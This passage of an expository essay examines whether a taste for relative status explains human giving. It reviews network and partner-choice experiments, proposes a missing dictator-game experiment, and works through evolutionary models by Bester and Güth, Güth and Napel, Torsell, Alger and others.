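When people can change partners, generous people can find each other more easily, but hostile people can also find victims more easily. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated agents whose behaviour and ties both change over time. Forber and Smead's earlier model had to assume that unlike players meet unusually often, but in the newer model such encounters can arise from the changing ties. According to Northeastern University's *Here's why spite spreads in people*, spite spread through the network until every agent was spiteful and cooperation had stopped.

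The status model has no separate act of spite, but dropping a stingy partner can amount to one, because the person who leaves usually loses status too. In that model, the threat of being dropped supports giving. The simulation by Fulker and colleagues suggests that harm that also hurts whoever inflicts it could just as well spread until nobody benefits from the network, though its agents don't seek status and no people took part.

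*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, an experiment with people, points in a similar direction. It compares networks that gave people different amounts of control over their ties. Both selfish and cooperative behaviour spread from neighbour to neighbour in fairly fixed networks, but only selfish behaviour spread in more changeable ones. This counts against the idea that the freedom to leave helps generosity spread, although it leaves open how much cooperation there is in total.

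People can also respond to a stingy neighbour without leaving, by giving less to that neighbour alone. Agents in the status model cannot, because they must give everyone the same share. Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023), in *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*, tested how much this restriction matters. They placed 2,205 Chinese students on grids of 49, where each student had four permanent neighbours and played one of three games for 50 rounds. Some students had to treat all four neighbours alike, while others could treat each differently.

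| | Everyone must treat neighbours alike | Everyone may treat neighbours differently |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: rate of cooperation | 14% | about 81% |
| Trust game: share of money entrusted | 28% | 84% |
| Ultimatum game: share of money offered | 62% | about 70% |

In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a neighbour costs 2 tokens and gives the neighbour 6. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. The percentages for the ultimatum game describe money that proposers divided among four neighbours, so they do not mean that any one neighbour received more than half.

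Kobe University, where one of the researchers works, stresses that free players were more cooperative from the first round. In that round of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 73% of the time, compared with about 40% for players who had to treat everyone alike. Over the whole game, most free players returned cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. These results can be explained without a wish to be ahead, because people who care only about money have good reason to cooperate with someone who can reward or punish them individually.

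The effect was by far the smallest in the ultimatum game, where an accepted offer only moves money from one player to another. Giving in the dictator game also only moves money, so one should not expect cooperation to rise as sharply there as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

In these experiments, the second player in the trust game is most like a dictator, because the first player has to accept their decision. Jia and colleagues always made second players return the same amount to every neighbour, but second players still returned more when first players could vary what they sent. They had also received more, which may explain some of the increase. The increase is also consistent with second players fearing that a disappointed neighbour would send them less next time.

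In two online experiments, Yuta Kawamura and Pat Barclay studied whether generosity attracts partners. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal*. Participants first saw how 20 possible partners had divided money in the past. One group saw partners who all had about $150 but gave away between 3% and 56% of it. Another saw partners who all gave about 30% but had between $16 and $280. The dollar amounts given were the same in both groups. Participants then had to choose a new partner and could learn beforehand either how wealthy or how generous they were, but not both.

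In the first experiment, with 350 people, 82% asked about generosity when partners differed in generosity, and 55% did so when partners differed in wealth. In the second, with 600 people, the figures were 90% and 61%. A third group, who didn't know how partners differed, asked about generosity 87% of the time. So people look for generosity by default but pay more attention to wealth when it varies a lot. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake.

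The request for information leaves the motive open, because a miser and a status seeker would both want to know a partner's wealth if everyone gave 30%. They would then choose opposite partners. A partner with wealth W gives 0.3W and keeps 0.7W. The miser gains 0.3W and wants the richest partner available. For someone who values money and a lead equally, and who compares only what the two now hold, the result is worth

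0.3W + (0.3W − 0.7W) = −0.1W

This person would do best with the partner who has $16. Observing which partners people choose would therefore be a simple test of the status view. People preferred wealthy newcomers in the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, which suggests that most would choose the rich partner.

In an earlier experiment, people sometimes gave up money for a fairer partner. Nichola Raihani of University College London and Pat Barclay had people choose partners for an online sharing game in 2016. As IBTimes UK's *Generosity is a turn-on when picking partners to play with* reports, generous people with little to offer were more popular than rich but stingy ones. Most participants kept to this preference even when the partners' wealth could not change, according to The Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?*

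A status seeker might make the same choice. Suppose a rich partner gives a fifth of $10 and a poor partner gives half of $3. By the equal-weight formula, the rich partner's offer is worth −4 to the status seeker, who gets $2 while the partner keeps $8. The poor partner's offer is worth 1.5, because both end up with $1.50. But someone who dislikes being behind and takes no pleasure in being ahead would also tend to prefer the poor partner, as would someone who expects a fair person to be reliable.

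Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue that people who choose a willing partner over a more able one send a favourable signal about themselves. If so, the chooser is also competing for a good reputation, and competitive altruism operates on both sides of the partnership. This would give dictators a reason to share, but only if they have a motive that the status model leaves out.

### The experiment that is missing

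None of these experiments combines all the conditions the status model depends on. Cooperation creates wealth in Nishi's and Melamed's networks, and givers lose nothing in the Wi-Fi game. Duffy and Kornienko used real dictator games and a ranking by wealth, but their recipients could not leave and were not ranked. In Chiang's (2015) *Good Samaritans in Networks*, people could share their incomes with network neighbours, and inequality fell most where the very rich and the very poor were linked. That looks more like concern about inequality than a wish to stay ahead, but the experiment did not test what happens when partners can leave.

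In *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization* (Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic, 2025), people voted for the most redistribution in networks where the rich were most visible. But voting to redistribute other people's money is different from giving away one's own, and a poor voter may want redistribution for any of several reasons.

The missing experiment is a repeated dictator game in which people play with several neighbours, act as both giver and recipient, and make gifts that create no new wealth. It would need four versions, varying whether players can see their neighbours' wealth and whether they can drop partners. The main explanations of giving predict different results.

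| Motive | Effect of showing wealth when partners are fixed | Effect of showing wealth when partners can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be richer than neighbours | Less giving | More giving, especially by people with many partners |
| Money only, with partners who leave misers | Little change | Little change, but more giving than with fixed partners |
| Dislike of inequality | More giving from rich to poor | More giving from rich to poor |

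The prediction about people with many partners comes from the patrons in the status model, who have to give more than their clients. If a patron's wealth is hidden, partners cannot hold it against the patron. If a player dropped a generous partner because that partner had become rich, this would be better evidence for the status view than any average gift size, particularly if the player lost money by doing so.

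Such an experiment should also measure how rivalrous participants are beforehand, whereas Duffy and Kornienko measured this afterwards. If the status model is right, people with rivalrous partners should give more than people with easygoing ones, even if the givers themselves do not care about being ahead.

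## Whether a taste for relative standing would survive selection

The status model has no selection, so its agents would keep wanting to be richer than their neighbours even if this ruined them. For the preference to survive in an evolving population, people who had it would have to do at least as well materially as people who cared only about money.

### How the indirect evolutionary approach works

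Economists study such questions with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, surveys the results. The models usually follow the same steps:

1. Each person inherits a preference, such as a liking for money or for being ahead.
2. People meet at random and play a game. Each makes the choice they like best, given what the other does.
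3. Their choices determine how much each of them receives.
4. Preferences whose holders receive more than average become more common in the next generation.

A modeller tests whether a preference is stable by starting with a population in which everyone has it and adding a few mutants with a different one. The mutants spread if they receive more on average than everyone else. A preference for being ahead can spread only by changing how its holders act or how others treat them.

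### A single dictator game between strangers

In a single dictator game, a status seeker keeps everything, and so does someone who cares only about money. If each person is equally likely to be dictator or recipient, both types average half the sum, so selection favours neither. The population could drift from one preference to the other without any change in behaviour.

Selection acts against givers, who receive as much as anyone else but keep less. Averaged over the roles of dictator and recipient, someone who gives away a share x of the sum earns x/2 less than someone who gives nothing, which is 14% of the sum for a gift of 28%.

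Recipients in the dictator game make no decisions, so a recipient who hates having less than others gets the same amount as one who doesn't mind. If selection favours a taste for relative standing, the advantage must therefore come from other games, or from the freedom to choose and leave partners.

### A game in which the preference changes the opponent's behaviour

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth examined a game in which two people each choose how much effort to make. Player i's material payoff is

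s_i(k·s_j + m − s_i)

Here s_i and s_j are the two efforts, m is a basic return to effort, and k is a number between −1 and 1. Each player's effort makes the other's more productive if k is positive, as in teamwork, and less productive if k is negative, as when two people fish in the same lake.

Each player maximises their own payoff plus α times the other's. A positive α means altruism, zero means selfishness, and a negative α means a willingness to lose something to make the other lose more. Bester and Güth considered only values of α from 0 to 1. *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (Possajennikov, 2000) was among the papers that extended the analysis to negative values.

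The effort player i likes best satisfies

m + k·s_j − 2s_i + αk·s_j = 0

which gives

s_i = [m + (1 + α)k·s_j] / 2

When one player's effort rises by one unit, the other's changes by (1 + α)k/2. Because of this reaction, an unselfish preference can benefit the player who holds it.

Suppose everyone has the weight α, and a mutant with a slightly different weight makes slightly more effort. Per unit of extra effort, the mutant's material payoff changes by

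(m + k·s_j − 2s_i) + k·s_i × (1 + α)k/2

The part in the first brackets is the direct effect, and the rest comes from the opponent's reaction. By the condition for the best effort, the direct effect equals −αk·s_j. The two efforts are almost equal, so the mutant gains nothing by differing only if

α = (1 + α)k/2, or α = k/(2 − k)

The stable weight therefore equals the opponent's reaction. Selection favours some altruism if my extra effort makes you work harder, because altruism commits me to an effort that you will match. If you hold back instead, selection favours some hostility, which commits me to taking more and leads you to take less.

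| With m = 10 | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | 1/3 | −0.2 |
| Payoff of each player if both are selfish | 44.4 | 16.0 |
| Payoff of each player if both have the stable weight | 46.9 | 15.6 |

In the fishing example, selection makes everyone slightly poorer. A hostile mutant does well at first because selfish opponents give way, but the advantage disappears once everyone is hostile.

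A status seeker who values wealth and a lead over the other player equally puts a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff. Alger works through this case with k = −0.5. Two selfish players each make an effort of 4 and earn 16. When a status seeker meets a selfish player, the status seeker makes an effort of 4.52 and the selfish player 3.87. The status seeker earns 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that two selfish players each earn, so status seekers can invade.

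Status seekers cannot take over, however, because two of them earn 14.81 each when they meet, while a selfish player who meets one earns 14.98. The stable weight of −0.2 describes someone who values their lead a quarter as much as their wealth. In general, the weight on the lead settles at −k/2 when k is negative, so it stays below one half in this game. The agents in the status model put a weight of 1 on each lead, which is more than this kind of competition could sustain.

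For a preference to spread, the people who hold it must earn more than the population average, not just more than their opponents. Kockesen, Ok and Sethi, in *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, identify conditions under which people who care about relative payoffs earn more than the selfish people in their own group. The teamwork version of the effort game shows why this may not be enough for the preference to spread. With k = 0.5, a status seeker earns 43.1 against a selfish partner's 41.6, but two selfish partners earn 44.4 each. In a large population where most people are selfish, the status seeker therefore earns more than their partner but still leaves fewer descendants than average.

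### Why the preference has to be visible

These results assume that players can see each other's preferences. If they can't, the selfish fisher has no reason to fish less and keeps an effort of 4. The status seeker then chooses 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 a selfish player would have earned. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) shows that only selfish preferences are stable in this game when players cannot observe them. Alger describes similar results for a much wider class of games, provided the population is large and people meet at random.

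People do learn about each other's characters, so it is as unrealistic to assume that preferences are completely hidden as to assume that they are completely visible. But a visible preference can be imitated. Someone who looked ready to fight for every fish, but quietly made the most profitable choice, would get the same concessions while giving up less. To survive selection, a taste for relative standing therefore needs to be hard to fake as well as easy to recognise.

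### Mixing dictator and ultimatum games

A preference that has no effect in the dictator game may still matter to someone who also plays the ultimatum game. In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2005) studied people who play both games and can see how much their opponents dislike inequality. Chance decides which game each pair plays and who divides the money.

In the dictator game alone, selection removes any dislike of inequality strong enough to produce a gift. In the ultimatum game, the same dislike has an advantage, because a proposer has to offer more to someone who would refuse a small share. Güth and Napel consider the case where each person has one level of inequality aversion for both games and both roles.

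The answer depends on how discomfort at being ahead grows with the size of the lead. If discomfort grows ever more slowly, ultimatum offers settle at 25% and dictators give nothing, however often people play each game. If it grows ever faster, dictators may give, but only when more than about 80.5% of encounters are ultimatum games. The table gives some results of Güth and Napel's formula for the second case.

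| Share of encounters that are ultimatum games | Offer in the ultimatum game | Gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80.5% | 41% | 0% |
| 83% | 47% | 25% |
| 87% | 49% | 33% |

Gifts rise from zero to a quarter of the sum when the share of ultimatum games increases by less than three percentage points. The model can therefore produce human levels of giving, but only with the right form of discomfort and in a narrow range of environments.

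These dictators give because the model ties their aversion to being ahead to their aversion to being behind, which brings them better offers. When Güth and Napel let the two evolve separately, aversion to being behind grows strong, while aversion to being ahead stays too weak to affect behaviour. People then demand equal treatment as responders and keep everything as dictators. Adding a three-player ultimatum game, in which one player has no say and ends up with nothing, does not change the result.

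A status seeker behaves this way. Someone who gives equal weight to wealth and to a lead over the other player refuses anything below a third, by the threshold derived earlier. If proposers can see this, a status seeker among misers earns the whole sum as proposer and a third as responder, or two-thirds on average, while misers average half when they play each other. A miser among status seekers has to offer a third as proposer and receives almost nothing as responder, for an average of one-third. Stronger status seekers get better offers, so selection would keep strengthening the preference until offers approached one half.

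The ultimatum game is thus a plausible reason for a visible taste for standing to evolve, and adding dictator games does not weaken that reason. But the taste doesn't make anyone give in those dictator games. Among preferences that help a responder, status seeking is one of the least damaging to its holder's payoff, because it never leads the holder to be generous.

### When a recipient can leave

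If partners are free to leave, the same advantage could lead to gifts. Snellman and colleagues did not include selection, but their equations for an isolated pair without living costs are enough to calculate what each type would earn. The table assumes that agents know when a partner will leave and give no more than they need to.

| Material payoff per round | Partner wants status | Partner wants only money |
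|---|---|---|
| Agent wants status | 1 | 4/3 |
| Agent wants only money | 2/3 | 1 |

The agent that wants status earns more, whoever its partner is. The preference would spread from a few agents to the whole population, and gifts would rise from nothing to half of the sum. Agents with even stronger preferences would then earn even more, so gifts would rise towards the entire sum, although everyone would eventually earn 1 per round again.

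This is the best evolutionary case for the status model, since selection would favour the preference and the preference would produce giving. However, it requires agents to leave when a partner's tally turns negative, even though leaving lowers their own status. The advantage therefore comes at least as much from the willingness to leave as from the wish to be ahead.

Partners must also know what the status seeker will tolerate. Among misers who cannot foresee being dropped, the first status seeker would leave one partner after another and earn very little. Where better partners are easy to find, as in the partner-choice model of Debove and colleagues, someone who wants only resources will also walk away from a bad offer, so selection could produce this behavior without a taste for standing.

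### Learning about a partner instead of seeing their preferences

People who interact repeatedly can respond to a partner's behavior without knowing the motive behind it. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell uses this idea to compare selfish and inequity-averse people. Each person has one partner for life, and the two divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds. Each claims 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units at the same time as the other, and if the claims total more than 10, neither gets anything.

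Players begin with random expectations, count how often their partner makes each claim, and choose the claim they expect to satisfy them most. Inequity-averse players subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares, whether they are behind or ahead. The table shows the average lifetime totals. Two players who split the sum equally every time would get 250 each.

| | Selfish partner | Inequity-averse partner |
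|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse player | 236 | 234 |

Inequity-averse players earn more than selfish ones with either type of partner, so they take over the population. One reason is that two inequity-averse players settle on a division after about 2.8 rounds, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players. Inequity-averse players are also slower to give in. When a mixed pair settles on an unequal division, the inequity-averse player gets the larger share about three times as often as the selfish one.

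Torsell did not include status seekers, but the same rules show how they would behave. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to make a low or a medium claim. A selfish player gives in and claims 2.5 once the chance of a high claim exceeds one half, and an inequity-averse player does so once it exceeds two-thirds. A status seeker who values wealth and a lead over the partner equally never gives in, because getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is worse for them than both getting nothing.

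This stubbornness would help against a partner who gives in, but it would badly hurt two status seekers playing each other. Each makes the high claim whenever they think the other is more likely to make a low claim than a medium one. With random expectations, both start with the high claim in a quarter of pairs. They then see only high claims, which don't change how likely they think a low claim is relative to a medium one, so they get nothing for all 50 rounds. Two status seekers therefore cannot average more than about 188, well below the 228 of two selfish players.

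Refusing to end up with less than the other person can thus be an advantage in bargaining, and inequity-averse people have that advantage without the same risk of deadlock. Torsell cautions that the result covers only two types of people and one game, and that inequity aversion might do badly elsewhere. It does badly in the dictator game if it is strong enough to make people give.

### Competition within groups and between them

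So far, material payoff has stood in for reproductive success. The two can differ in small groups, as in the finite populations that favour spite, because a neighbour's gain may leave one's own children without a place. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, derive the preferences that would be stable under such conditions, even if nobody could observe other people's preferences.

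Their population lives in many groups of equal size. Adults play a game, and the results affect how many of them survive and how many young they have. Some of the young migrate, and then all compete for the vacant places. When the game has only small effects on survival and reproduction, a stable preference in groups of two has three parts:

(1 − λ)(1 − r) × own payoff
\+ (1 − λ)r × own payoff if the other person did the same
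\+ λ(1 − r) × (own payoff − the other's payoff)

Here r is the chance that the neighbour inherited the preference from the same recent ancestor, and λ measures how much a neighbour's gain harms one's own reproductive success. The last part is a taste for relative standing. Alger and colleagues call the middle part a Kantian concern, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

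If half of the young migrate and no adults survive, λ and r are both 1/7. A person then values their lead one-sixth as much as their own payoff. If only a tenth migrate, they value the lead about twice as much as their own payoff. Selection can therefore favour a strong concern for standing even if others cannot see it.

Low migration also keeps relatives together, which strengthens the Kantian concern. In this version of the model, the two effects cancel out, and people behave as if they were selfish. Alger and colleagues measure the net effect by how much of their own payoff people would give up for each unit a neighbour gains. The table shows the results of their formulas for populations in which half of the young look outside their own group for a place or for someone to copy.

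| How the next generation forms | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No adults survive | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the adults survive | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| No adults survive, and each group has a 40% chance of war | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The young copy adults they find attractive, with no loyalty to their parents | −0.20 | −0.03 |

War makes neighbours valuable in the model of Alger and colleagues, which assumes that richer groups are more likely to win and that the winners take over the losers' territory. In a group of ten, a 5% chance of war per generation is enough to remove the taste for being ahead of one's neighbours, and a higher risk turns it into goodwill towards them. Copying has the opposite effect, because people who might have copied you may copy an attractive neighbour instead. A taste for standing is therefore most likely to influence behaviour where people live in small groups, learn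 their values by imitation and seldom fight outsiders.

None of these conditions makes people give in the dictator game. A gift costs the dictator one unit for each unit the recipient gains, and people in the table would give up at most 0.21 units for that gain. The Kantian concern doesn't lead to giving either, because if everyone gave equally, the gifts would cancel out and leave the world no richer.

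### Other people's consumption as information

A taste for relative standing could also evolve among people who are not competing. *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) models an environment that people do not fully understand. They may learn something about it from how much others consume, and selection can compensate for their ignorance by making their satisfaction depend on what others have. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2005) published a correction under the same title.

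If a forager comes home with little food and everyone else has little as well, the season is probably bad, and searching harder may waste energy. If the neighbours are eating well, food is available and the forager is probably looking in the wrong place. Someone who feels dissatisfied only when others have more will search harder at the right times, without having to work out why.

An important advantage of this explanation over the previous ones is that the preference can be useful even if others cannot see it, nobody gives way to it, and a neighbour's success does no harm. The explanation also fits the common observation that people compare themselves with those around them, whose circumstances are the most informative about their own.

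It gives much less support to the rest of the status model. A forager who learns from the neighbours benefits by catching up with them, but gains nothing if they become poorer. An inherited feeling may be too crude to distinguish the two. If being behind feels bad, a person may be just as relieved when a rival loses food as when they find some themselves. Refusing low offers and dropping rich partners could then be side effects of a feeling that evolved for another purpose. They would survive selection only if they reduced fitness by less than the information increased it.

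### Attitudes that change within a lifetime

People could also come to care about others without inheriting that concern. *The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2026) describes people, called "homo felix", who adjust their attitudes to whatever makes them happiest. Their happiness depends on their own payoff, the happiness of the people they deal with, and a baseline that includes things like health and security. Caring about others, or resenting them, reduces the happiness they get from their own payoff.

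In this model, well-off people tend to stay selfish, while worse-off people become prosocial. Suppose two people have payoffs of 10 and 2, both have a baseline of zero, and someone who cares fully about the other gets 60% of the other's happiness in place of their own payoff. The poorer person has a happiness of 2 if they stay selfish and 6 if they care fully about the richer person. The richer person has 10 if they stay selfish and would lose by caring fully about the poorer person.

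Agents in the status model react to wealth in the opposite way, since they resent a neighbour who gets richer. People in the happiness model become spiteful only when someone's baseline is negative, and they direct their spite at the worst off. With the payoffs in the example, a poor dictator who could divide one more unit would give all of it to the rich person, and a rich dictator would give nothing. That would be an odd way to explain human generosity, although people in the experiment by Melamed and colleagues did prefer richer newcomers as partners.

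Princepe and colleagues do not model selection or let people choose their partners, so their results are little evidence of which attitudes would last over generations. In the example, the poor dictator's happiness rises to 6.6 after the gift, compared with 3 for a selfish person who kept the unit. However, the giver's material payoff is 2, while the selfish person's is 3. If children inherited these attitudes, and people with higher material payoffs had more children, selection would favour the selfish person's attitude even though it brings less happiness.
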